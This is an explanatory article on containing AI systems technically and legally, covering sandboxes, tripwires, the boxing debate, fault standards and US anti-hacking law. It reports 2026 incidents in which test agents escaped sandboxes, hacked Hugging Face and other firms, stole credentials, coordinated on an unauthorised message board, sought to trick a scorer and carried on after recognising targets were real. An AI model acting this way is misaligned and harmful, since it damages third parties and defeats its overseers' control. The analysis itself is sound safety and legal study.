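# Legal and technical containment of AI systems: what statutes can constrain

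## What do legal and technical containment of an AI system mean?

Containment of an AI system means keeping what the system can reach and do within limits that people have chosen. Technical containment uses engineering measures that restrict the system directly, whatever it tries. Legal containment uses duties, prohibitions, liability or official orders, which act on people and companies because a court cannot fine or imprison a program.

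Legal and technical containment became practical matters with the arrival of AI agents, which pursue a task through many steps using tools such as a browser, a terminal (a window for typing commands to a computer) or other software. A chatbot without tools can only produce text, but an agent can log in to a machine, install a program and send files elsewhere. In 2026, agents being tested broke into the systems of real organisations.

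### Technical containment and the older idea of boxing

Developers layer several containment measures. The innermost is usually a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from other systems, in which people can run or test software. The agent has what looks like an ordinary computer with its own files, but a layer of software underneath blocks anything that would touch the real machine. Network isolation restricts connections out of that environment. Its strictest form is the air gap, which allows no connection to outside networks. A looser form allows connections only to a short list of addresses. Limited permissions restrict the tools and accounts the agent can use. For example, it might have a read-only copy of a database or a password that expires after an hour.

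Monitoring means that people or other programs watch what the agent does and log it. A tripwire is an automatic alarm that halts the run when something forbidden happens. Weight protection keeps others from obtaining the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of them can run the model without the developer's other safeguards. Shutdown controls let the operator stop the running program and cancel its passwords, but they work only on copies running on machines the operator controls.

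*The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) set two goals for containing artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system about as capable as a human at most mental work). The system must not tamper with its surroundings without authorisation, and the testers' observations must stay reliable. Because of the second goal, disconnecting the system from the network is not enough. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy pointed out in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) that such an air gap does not stop a system from falsifying its test results, disabling the monitoring or altering the hardware it runs on.

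They also searched the public database of known security flaws for common sandboxing products. Every major product they checked had had a critical vulnerability discovered within the previous two years. Those flaws are old now, but the worry was that new ones kept appearing at a steady rate, which matters more when the software inside the sandbox is itself good at finding them. They proposed combining different kinds of barriers, so that a flaw in one does not defeat the whole system of containment, and putting internal barriers around the tripwires, so that the AI system can neither disable them nor learn what they are. These measures do not guarantee containment, and Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) use the theory of computation to argue in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that no general procedure could guarantee it for every possible program.

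Containment also burdens developers. Babcock and colleagues feared that a container incompatible with researchers' usual tools would tempt someone to break a vital part of it to get their work done. *The AGI Containment Problem* says that the measures proposed up to then seemed too burdensome for any project with competitors. This is one reason to require containment of all developers by law, since a developer that contains its systems carefully will otherwise fall behind rivals that do not.

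The idea has an older name, "boxing", and comes from ordinary computer security. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Lampson asked how to run a program so that it could pass information only to the program that had called it. Writers on AI later asked how to confine machines more intelligent than the people guarding them. Eric Drexler, an early theorist of nanotechnology, held that people could confine such machines and safely study what they produced. Vinge, in *Technological Singularity* (1993), thought confinement "intrinsically impractical". He argued that if you were locked in your house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than you, you would surely find a way out over years of your own time.

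Vinge considered building rules into the machine's mind instead, but he expected competition to defeat that as well, since any rules strict enough to work would leave the machine weaker than an unrestricted one. He also doubted that prohibition would work, writing that forbidding such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". In the founding text of scepticism about technical confinement, Vinge therefore rejected legal bans too, because he expected others to ignore them, whereas his objection to confinement was that the machine would be clever enough to escape.

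In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, turned the argument about the box into a game. He played an AI sealed in hardware with a single text channel to the outside, another person played the gatekeeper, and they talked for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper had not chosen to release the AI by the end, Yudkowsky paid a small sum, 10 dollars in the first test and 20 in the second. He kept the conversations secret and called the results strictly anecdotal, which is fair: two chats between humans are thin evidence about machines. The game did fix attention on the human at the door. Others proposed giving that human less to be tempted by, as with the "oracle" of *Thinking inside the box*, an AI that does nothing in the world except answer questions. (Its verdict was that even so narrow a system poses considerable problems of control.)

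Most of this writing is about a scheming AI sealed inside a machine. But developers deliberately give today's agents tools and network access, because agents are not much use without them, and one wrong setting can let an agent escape without persuading anyone. Babcock and colleagues proposed containment as a way to test systems safely until developers could build ones that did not need it, not as a lasting solution.

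### Legal containment

The standard account of how law differs from engineering comes from Lessig (1999). *The Law of the Horse*, his article on internet law, lists four constraints on what people do: law, social norms, markets and what he called architecture. Architecture is the physical world as people find it or have built it. Its equivalent on the internet is code, the software and hardware that determine what a user can do. Architecture constrains people at the moment they act ("one doesn't walk through a brick wall only to be punished later on"), whereas law threatens punishment afterwards.

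In Lessig's diagram, all four constraints act on a single subject at once. When that subject is an AI agent, a technical barrier still acts on it directly, but a fine falls on someone else. Lawyers call the person or company bound by a legal duty or order its addressee, and the addressee of an AI statute is a developer, an operator or a user. The statute keeps the agent within limits only if the addressee, fearing a penalty, a claim for compensation or an official order, changes the agent or its sandbox. A sandbox needs no such intermediary while the agent is running, but someone must build it properly beforehand, and the law can regulate that work.

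Lessig described this indirect route. A government that wants less smoking can ban cigarettes, tax them or pay for advertisements against them. It can also limit the nicotine, so that the law works through the product. He expected this last kind of rule to be the most effective online, and sketched a statute that would require web browsers to include a "kids mode" telling websites that the user is a minor, and require the sites to block adult material for those users. A statute that requires an AI developer to isolate its test machines works the same way. *Demystifying Lessig* (Mayer-Schonberger, 2008) criticizes the core of Lessig's theory, starting with the role it gives to markets. That criticism does not affect the difference in timing between a technical barrier and a legal penalty, because the difference does not depend on how markets behave.

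A statute can bear on technical containment in four ways.

| What the statute does | One example | Whom it reaches, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Requires containment | The European Union's AI Act: providers of the most capable general-purpose models must keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure against attack | The developer, before anything goes wrong |
| Punishes those who breach a barrier | The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA), the main US federal anti-hacking statute: it covers, among other things, taking information through intentional, unauthorised access to a computer | The intruder, after the breach |
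| Makes someone pay when containment fails | The European Union's Product Liability Directive of 2024, which treats software as a product | The manufacturer, after the damage |
| Orders a system stopped or data deleted | The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data-protection law: an authority can ban the processing of personal data and order its erasure | Whoever controls or processes the data, once the authority has found out |

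Only the first of these clearly comes before the event. In *Mapping AI Policy*, a guide for American lawmakers, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) treat the choice between preventing harm and responding to it as a basic one. They note that liability for damages does some of both, because it compensates the victim and the prospect of paying makes companies more careful. They see the strongest case for prevention where harm comes fast or cannot be undone. An agent inside a stranger's network fits that description fairly well, since it can copy a database long before anyone takes legal action. Against prevention, they argue that it requires lawmakers to predict the harm, which is difficult for a technology with so many uses, and that a wrong guess burdens harmless activity. Developers pay for prevention first and usually pass the cost on to customers, whereas under a rule that only responds to harm,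 the victim bears the loss and then has to seek compensation.

American law has so far taken cautious steps toward prevention. As Curl and Rozenshtein describe them, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, require large developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, with civil penalties for failing to do so. These duties fall well short of requiring containment. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) proposes going further. It draws on nuclear licensing, which requires a reactor to have accident-prevention features before it may operate, and suggests air-gapping and measures against the theft of weights as the equivalents for AI.

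### The legal terms and the ladder of fault

A statute is a law that a legislature has enacted in writing. Court-made law consists of rules that judges have built up by deciding cases, and in the United States and England much of the law on careless harm is of this kind. Someone whom an AI agent has harmed can therefore often sue without waiting for a statute on AI. (The European Union has two forms of its own. A regulation, such as the GDPR, applies directly in every member state; a directive sets out what each state must write into its national law.)

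Criminal liability means that the state prosecutes and a court can imprison or fine the defendant if the case is proved to a very high standard. Civil liability usually means that one party sues another for compensation, with a lower standard of proof, though a regulator can also seek a civil penalty. One event can lead to both. An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it, and defying one is punishable. Jurisdiction is the power of a court or authority over a particular person, place or event, and an order made without it has no legal force.

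Laws differ in what a prosecutor or claimant must prove about the defendant's state of mind. From most to least demanding, the standards are intention, knowledge, recklessness, negligence and strict liability. A hypothetical case illustrates the difference. A company is testing how well an agent finds security holes. The target is a dummy server inside a sandbox, but the sandbox has an open route to the internet. The agent fails to find the dummy server, tries a similar-looking address, and gets into a small accounting firm's server. It copies the client files and knocks the server offline for a day.

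If the law requires intention, the prosecutor must show that the developer wanted the agent to enter a server like that one. Nobody wanted that, so the case fails unless a court treats the agent's aim as the developer's.

Knowledge means being aware that something is happening or is practically certain to happen. In a variation of the example, an engineer notices the strange address in the log at ten o'clock and lets the run continue until noon because the results are interesting. Courts commonly attribute to a company what its staff learn on the job, so the developer had knowledge during those two hours.

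Recklessness is taking a serious and unjustified risk that one is aware of. Suppose nobody looked at the log that morning, but a run the week before had also reached the outside, and the team had discussed it and then started the new run without closing the route. Starting that run looks very much like recklessness.

Negligence is failing to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken, whether or not one was aware of the risk. Here the team had never noticed the open route, and the court has to decide whether a careful developer would have tested for outgoing connections before running a hacking agent. A careful developer probably would have, since such a check takes little effort. But the answer depends on evidence of what comparable developers do, and the industry has had little time to establish common practices.

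Strict liability is liability for harm without proof of fault. The accounting firm would only have to show that the agent caused the damage, even if the developer had been careful. Product-liability law comes close to strict liability. The claimant does not have to prove carelessness but must still prove that the product was defective.

The open route and the damage are the same in every version, but the developer's level of fault differs. Crimes usually require a higher level of fault than compensation does, with exceptions both ways. The developer's level of fault depends on evidence of who had read what and when, and much of that evidence comes from the monitoring layer. For example, a log that an engineer read and ignored can prove knowledge. Keeping fewer logs is a poor way to avoid liability, since running a hacking agent without watching it is itself strong evidence of negligence.

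## What happened when AI agents left their test environments in 2026?

In July 2026 a test at OpenAI led to an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The test went wrong in much the same way as the imaginary one that ended in an accounting firm's server. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, then searched its records and found four incidents in which its agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Nobody had told the agents to attack any of these organisations.

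### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. Each agent worked in a sandbox that was supposed to keep it off the internet. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI left out safeguards its products have, such as filters that block hacking requests. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of what followed, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, played a smaller part.

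According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the barriers failed on 8 July, when agents reached the public internet. On 9 July they took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud-computing company, and used it as their base. Early on 11 July they first took confidential data from Hugging Face's production systems, which serve its users. Less than 13 hours after first running code on a single machine there, they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines. The intrusion continued until 13 July.

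Hugging Face's own monitoring software flagged the attack. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous agent had broken in and that the company had told law enforcement. Hugging Face did not know which model was responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

On 19 July an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI's network led its staff to the ExploitGym test. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that its attacker had taken the same credentials. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that its agents were probably responsible, and disclosed this publicly on 21 July. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face's chief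 executive, Clement Delangue, saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. It was unclear whether his company would withdraw its complaint.

OpenAI's technical report came out on 26 August, together with one by outside investigators, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the agents' behaviour. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) puts the number of agents at about 1,200, each working in its own sandbox. The agents communicated through an improvised message board that OpenAI had not authorised, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

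Hugging Face inferred that the agents had come to steal the test's solutions. The investigators could read the agents' written reasoning, and the most common motive they found there was to learn how the automatic scorer worked in order to trick it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that most agents already had the correct answer by cheating, but had wrongly concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. The attack earned them no extra points. One agent's reasoning included the sentence "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm", and it paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. (What such a log proves about the people running the test is a question for anti-hacking law.)

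### How long the attack lasted and what it damaged

Published figures for the attack's length differ because they cover different parts of it. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions, according to its analysis as quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). These actions span about four and a half days, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, and include the agents' preparations outside Hugging Face. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* gives roughly two and a half days because it counts only the time inside the company's own infrastructure.

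OpenAI's dates support the shorter figure for the intrusion itself. OpenAI puts the first confirmed leak from a Hugging Face machine at 04:38 on 11 July, about 57 and a half hours before the last action that Hugging Face recovered. The investigators covered 7 to 13 July because OpenAI had asked them to examine that period. The figure of 17,600 actions is a minimum because it includes only those Hugging Face could recover, and OpenAI gives no total.

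According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took passwords and keys for databases, cloud accounts and the company's internal messaging. Hugging Face says the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, all apparently related to the test challenges, and it found no tampering with the public models it hosts. It still had to rebuild the compromised machines and replace the stolen credentials. The agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters on 19 July, though OpenAI reports no effect on its customers.

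### The warnings before July

OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. By 26 May, agents in training runs had accessed the internet without permission, and an internal team saw some of this activity around that time. Also on 26 May, other agents used Hugging Face users' credentials to create material on that platform. OpenAI regards this incident as unconnected with the July intrusion.

On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run. The on-call team advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after an internal server failed, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, blocked the weaknesses it had identified and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026)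 described this as a failure to notice and act on several warnings.

This resembles the version of the accounting-firm example in which the team knew of an earlier escape and started a new run anyway. Two differences favour OpenAI. It had made repairs before restarting, and it says the leaders handling the July incident did not understand the importance of the message board that another team had seen in May. The second difference is weaker because a court may well treat what the other team saw as OpenAI's own knowledge. Even so, knowing that agents had misbehaved inside the network falls short of knowing that they would attack an outside company.

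The account of these warnings comes from OpenAI, which hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. METR and Redwood took no payment, and OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of agent runs. But their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards and the quality of its investigation from their review, and they did not see OpenAI's report before it came out. Their work is therefore good evidence of what the agents did in July but little evidence of what managers should have known in June.

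### Anthropic's four cases

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. The review began on 23 July, and Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents, involving six runs. It sent notices to the three affected organisations on 27 July and disclosed the incidents publicly on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed the incidents.

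The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that supplied the test environment, had left the connection open, so the agents could reach the internet without breaking out. The models had been through their normal safety training but lacked the filters and monitoring that Anthropic adds to its public versions.

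Anthropic considers the case involving Claude Opus 4.7 the most serious. In four runs, the model broke into a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In each run, the model eventually acknowledged in its written reasoning that the system was real, but continued.

Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials stolen from it to get further into the company's infrastructure. Anthropic's figure of three affected organisations seems to exclude the owners of the other 14 systems. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that such an upload would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but it later concluded that its environment was staged.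 In the third case, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

CBS News' *Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company says* describes the fourth case, which happened earlier, in January, and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally made its target unreachable and tried eight times to quit the exercise, but another configuration mistake kept it from quitting. It then broke into a third party's machine, changed the settings and read someone's personal information. The session ended only when the model hit its usage limit.

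Anthropic's first search missed a fourth incident. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, the company found the overlooked test sessions in August and announced the incident on 9 September, after notifying everyone affected. Infosecurity Magazine reports that a wider search of 481 million transcripts found no further cases.

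In its July announcement, Anthropic described the incidents as mainly an operational failure. In its September announcement, it also blamed the models for "biased reasoning" and "recklessness". By "recklessness" it meant a tendency to keep working on the task even when this could cause harm, which is not the legal meaning of the word. Anthropic still thinks that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents. It has engaged METR to investigate, initially for eight weeks.

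### Who found out, and how late

In early September, Reuters reported that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and several other sites. The Straits Times notes that OpenAI had chosen not to disclose this before the Reuters report.

The five better-documented incidents compare as follows. The delays run from the intrusion to the developer's notice to the victim.

| Incident | Who ran the test | Barrier meant to hold | Safeguards deliberately off? | Who discovered the breach | Delay before notice | Harm |
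|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | OpenAI | Sandbox with controls on internet access | Yes | Hugging Face; OpenAI identified its own agents later | 9 days | Stolen credentials, private code and data; machines to rebuild |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic, with Irregular | Isolation from the internet, which was missing | Yes, except safety training | Anthropic | 88 days or more for the earliest of Anthropic's first three cases | Credentials taken; several hundred database rows exposed |
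| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic, with Irregular | The same | The same | Anthropic | As above | Malicious package on 15 systems; security company breached |
| Internal Claude research model | Anthropic, with Irregular | The same | The same | Anthropic | As above | One company's application compromised |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6, January | Anthropic | Isolation from the internet, which was missing | Yes, by Anthropic's usual practice in such tests | Anthropic | At least 182 days | Settings changed; personal information read |

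For Hugging Face, the nine days run from 11 to 20 July. Anthropic does not date its first three cases separately and says only that the earliest was in April. Even if that intrusion happened on the last day of the month, it came 88 days before the notices of 27 July. The fourth case happened in January and came to light no earlier than August, so the gap was at least 182 days. In Australia, an AI agent accessed a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June, and the government heard about it 84 days later, on 10 September.

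The delays are much shorter when measured from the date the developer found out. OpenAI informed Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, and Anthropic sent its first notices three days after finding the incidents. Most of the delay came before discovery, when nobody had read the evidence in the developers' own logs. A legal duty to report quickly after discovery would have done little to shorten it unless developers also had a duty to look for incidents.

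Both companies had switched off safeguards that they say would have helped. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, a second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. These are the companies' own tests of their own products. Switching safeguards off is legitimate, because otherwise the test measures the filter and not the model, but the sandbox then has to hold without them. Anthropic concedes that checking every route to the internet before the tests began could have prevented its incidents or made them less likely.

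## Does anti-hacking law apply when an AI agent breaks in without being told to?

A person who deliberately did to Hugging Face what OpenAI's agents did would almost certainly have committed a federal crime. But nobody at OpenAI wanted the agents to do this, and the offences in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) depend on what the accused intended. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish of the law firm Ballard Spahr noted in *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) that no court had yet ruled on how to measure intent when an AI system carries out the intrusion. Lawyers disagree, mostly over the word "intentionally" and whose intention it refers to.

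### What the CFAA forbids

The CFAA's list of offences, as published in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, begins with the word "Whoever". *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) points out that a general federal definition of that word includes corporations, so a prosecutor can charge OpenAI or Anthropic as a company. An AI model is different because American law treats it as property. Someone might argue that a model fits the CFAA's own definition of "person", which ends with "legal or other entity", but even if that argument succeeded, a court could not punish the model.

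A "protected computer" includes any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce or communication. A computer outside the United States can qualify if its use affects American commerce. The definition covers Hugging Face's servers and practically every other machine on the internet.

The CFAA does not define "without authorization", but the difficult cases involve people who had some right to be on the system, not agents that get in with stolen passwords and unknown software flaws. In *Van Buren* (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed the related phrase "exceeds authorized access".

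It doesn't help the company much that a program carried out the break-in. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American case law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, according to *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a guide for businesses by the law firm Dickinson Wright. On that view, when the agents accessed Hugging Face's machines, OpenAI accessed them. Whether OpenAI did so intentionally is a separate question, and each offence requires a slightly different state of mind.

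| Offence | Conduct and state of mind | Result | Longest prison term for a first offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| § 1030(a)(2)(C) | Intentionally accessing a computer without authorization | Obtaining information from a protected computer | 1 year, or 5 in aggravated cases, such as information worth over $5,000 |
| § 1030(a)(5)(A) | Knowingly causing the transmission of a program, information, code or command | Intentionally causing damage to a protected computer | Usually 10 years if the harm is on a statutory list, otherwise 1 |
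| § 1030(a)(5)(B) | Intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorization | Recklessly causing damage | 5 years if the harm is on the same list, otherwise 1 |
| § 1030(a)(5)(C) | Intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorization | Causing damage and loss, with no state of mind required | 1 year |

The statutory list includes losses of at least $5,000 within a year, a threat to public health or safety, and damage to ten or more protected computers within a year.

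"Damage" means impairing the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. On a plain reading, copying a file is not damage, because the original is still there and still works. So § 1030(a)(2) is the natural offence to consider for Claude Opus 4.7, which reached several hundred rows of a company's database. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 changed settings on a stranger's machine, which looks like damage. Claude Mythos 5's malicious package ran on 15 systems, and if it impaired them, the harm passes the ten-computer threshold.

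### Going through the offences for a test that escaped

According to OpenAI's report, the agents entered protected computers without permission and downloaded private code, which is most of what a prosecutor would need to prove under § 1030(a)(2)(C). But the statute also requires intent, and OpenAI's staff intended the agents to attack practice targets inside a sandbox, not to enter Hugging Face.

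The Anthropic cases raise the same difficulty in a slightly different way. In the Opus 4.7 test, people did choose the target's name, but they meant a fictional company's machine, which the supplier had set up for the model to break into. The model went after a real company of that name and reached a computer without authorisation, although the people had intended authorised access.

The offence in § 1030(a)(5)(A) is harder to prove here than the other three. The prosecutor does not have to prove access, which would help in a case like the malicious package that Mythos 5 uploaded to a public registry for others to install. But the accused must knowingly cause the transmission and intend the damage, and nobody at Anthropic knew about the upload or wanted it to harm anyone.

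Section 1030(a)(5)(C) requires no guilty state of mind about the damage. Someone who deliberately breaks into a hospital's server just to look around, and accidentally crashes it, is guilty. But the entry must still be deliberate, so a developer that did not intend any entry does not commit this offence, however much damage its agent does.

### The argument from recklessness

Cohen and colleagues think prosecutors could use § 1030(a)(5)(B), an offence whose wording includes "recklessly". OpenAI took a highly capable model, told it to exploit software flaws, removed the safeguards and left a restricted connection to the outside. A prosecutor could call that reckless disregard of a known risk.

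There is decent evidence that OpenAI knew of some risk. Voss, a software developer who writes about technology, collects it in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* (2026). OpenAI staff helped write the May paper that introduced ExploitGym, the hacking test that the agents were taking in July. In its experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags (the hidden strings that prove a break-in), but only 120 counted, because it got the other 90 through flaws other than the assigned ones. In a run with OpenAI's normal filters switched on, the filters stopped the agent before its first action 88.2% of the time, and no attempt to exploit a flaw got through.

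The 90 flags prove less than they might seem to, because finding a different hole in a practice target falls short of attacking another company. The filter result is stronger evidence against OpenAI, which had measured how well the filters worked before running the July test without them. In OpenAI's defence, Above the Law's *OpenAI’s New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own* compares the test to taking the brakes off a car for a crash test. Removing safeguards is how the industry measures what a model can do, and OpenAI had tried to keep the agents contained. The earlier escapes in May, June and early July weaken that defence, but neither Above the Law nor Cohen and colleagues could consider them, because OpenAI had not yet published its technical report.

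Even if a jury finds OpenAI reckless, Voss is right that this is not enough, because the offences aimed at carelessness also require intentional access. Section 1030(a)(5)(B) covers someone who intentionally accesses a computer and recklessly causes damage. A developer that was only reckless about whether its agent would get out does not meet the requirement of intentional access.

Cohen and colleagues also cite Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, which directs the Attorney General to prioritise CFAA cases involving AI. They conclude that companies may now face legal exposure "that did not exist just a few months ago". An executive order can change which cases prosecutors pursue, but it cannot amend a statute.

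### The Morris worm

Cohen and colleagues rely on the obvious precedent, the Second Circuit's *United States v. Morris* (1991). Robert Tappan Morris, a Cornell graduate student, wanted to show how poor network security was. On 2 November 1988 he released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next.

Morris tried to keep the worm harmless. He designed it to use little computing time and to check whether each machine already had a copy. Since programmers could block the worm by making their machines falsely report a copy, he had it copy itself anyway every seventh time a machine reported one. He badly underestimated how often machines would be checked. Machines crashed at universities, military sites and medical research centres, and dealing with the worm cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000. Morris and a friend sent out instructions for killing the worm,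 but the network was too clogged for the message to arrive in time.

A jury convicted him under an earlier version of § 1030(a)(5), which covered anyone who intentionally accessed certain computers without authorization and thereby caused damage and a loss of $1,000 or more. He received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. On appeal he argued that the government should have had to prove he intended the damage as well as the access.

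The court disagreed, mainly because of how Congress had changed the wording. In the 1984 version, "knowingly" appeared before the access and again before the damage. In 1986 Congress wrote "intentionally" once, next to the access, and the court took this to mean that only the access had to be intentional.

Some of this applies readily to AI agents. Morris was convicted even though he did not choose the machines his worm entered, gave it no further instructions after releasing it, and took precautions against damage. A developer that sends an agent to break into strangers' computers could not defend itself by saying that the agent chose the targets or was instructed to avoid damage.

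But Morris built the worm to enter other people's computers. He devised four ways for it to get in, including guessing passwords. His case would resemble the July test if he had kept the worm on a closed laboratory network and it had escaped through a flaw in the laboratory's equipment. He would then have had a defence that he lacked in 1991, and the court's own reasoning would have supported it. The opinion cites a Senate report according to which Congress wanted to exclude "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access and to punish people who show a "clear intent to enter" someone else's files. Running a hacking agent in an insecure sandbox is careless, so although a prosecutor could rely on *Morris* over the damage, the defence could rely on it over the access, which is the element in dispute.

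The other case that Cohen and colleagues cite has the same limitation. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), Porsche sent a remote software update that damaged a vehicle's system, and the court held that the owner had adequately alleged intent. Although Porsche did not mean to damage the car, it deliberately sent the update to it.

### Can the company take on its agent's purpose?

The Senate report was also concerned about people who "stumble into" somebody else's files. That would be an odd description of the agents, which stole credentials, coordinated over a message board and continued for days. Above the Law therefore attributes the intent to the models, which it says were "certainly seeking to access Hugging Face’s system on purpose". It draws on Gervais and Nay's *The Phantom Agent*, which argues that the law should understand intent by its function rather than as a fact about someone's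 inner life. In Voss's summary of their argument, courts have always inferred and imputed intent to decide who is responsible for what, so they could treat an AI system as an agent without making it a legal person, and hold the humans behind it responsible for what it does.

The agents' logs fit this theory. Opus 4.7, for example, acknowledged that its target was real and carried on. If an employee had written such logs, a prosecutor would need little other evidence. But the logs are evidence about the employees who ran the test only if one of those employees read them in time to stop it.

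To convict the company, a court would need a rule that attributes the agent's purpose to the company. American law has such rules for people. Under respondeat superior, a company is criminally liable for what its employees do within the scope of their jobs. Mukherjee and Chang describe another rule, which attributes the intent of senior officers to the company. If an OpenAI engineer had hacked Hugging Face to improve a test score, OpenAI would probably have been liable under respondeat superior.

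However, models are not employees, as the law professor Gabriel Weil notes in comments reported by Voss. Weil compares two nightclub bouncers. The club is liable for one who handles guests too roughly at the door, but not for one who leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. The agents resemble the rough bouncer because they were pursuing the goal OpenAI had set, though by means it had forbidden. The employee rule does not apply to software, but if it did, it would fit these facts reasonably well.

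A second rule covers someone who commits a crime through a person or animal that cannot be guilty. Voss's example is an owner who orders his dog to attack. The owner is as guilty as if he had attacked the victim himself, but only because he wanted the attack, whereas OpenAI's staff did not want the AI agent to break in.

The attribution theory therefore has to treat the agent as a tool, so that its access counts as the company's, and also as something like an employee, so that it has an intention to pass on. These roles are incompatible because a tool has no intentions. Mukherjee and Chang accept that an AI system cannot have a guilty mind, but they propose that courts use its observable goal-directedness as a proxy when tracing fault back to the people who shaped it. That might show what a developer had built its agent to do, but it would not make an intention to win a practice exercise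 count as an intention to rob Hugging Face.

Legislators could adopt the theory at any time, but it would be a much bigger step for a court, because American courts resolve real doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. Even Above the Law concludes that OpenAI and its staff have a "very good case" against criminal responsibility.

Prosecutors were also cautious in the nearest comparable case. After an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, they found no basis to charge the company, although investigators had found that Uber had disabled the car's factory emergency braking. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment, but a test of an AI agent has no equivalent of a safety driver.

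### What a developer would have to know

Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), advice from another law firm, distinguishes three situations. If a user tells an agent to hack someone, the agent is a tool and the user is guilty. If the user gives a broad instruction to an agent with known hacking skills, the firm expects courts to ask how foreseeable the break-in was. If the agent does something its developer could not reasonably have anticipated, intent becomes much harder to prove, unless the developer had ignored earlier warnings or switched off safety controls.

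The middle case is a doubtful reading of the CFAA, because foreseeability is a negligence standard and an outcome can be foreseeable without anyone intending it. Alston & Bird's argument from wilful blindness is better. Under that doctrine, a person who deliberately avoids confirming a fact can count as knowing it. A developer that suspected its agents were inside someone else's network and told staff not to open the logs would face serious legal risk.

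Even wilful blindness may not be enough, because it can substitute for knowledge, but the CFAA requires intentional access. According to the Second Circuit, Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in § 1030(a)(2) in 1986 because it feared that the older word would cover people who had got into a file by accident. Still, if a company knows its agent is in a stranger's system and chooses to let it continue, a jury could reasonably find that the access after that point was intentional.

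OpenAI's published account does not go that far. Its staff knew that agents had misbehaved inside its own network, but neither they nor Anthropic's staff linked their agents to the break-ins elsewhere until the break-ins had ended. Unless further evidence shows that someone knew sooner, a criminal case under the CFAA looks weak against either company. Prosecutors would have a much stronger case against a developer that saw its agent inside another company's network and waited two hours to stop it.

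### Suing under the CFAA

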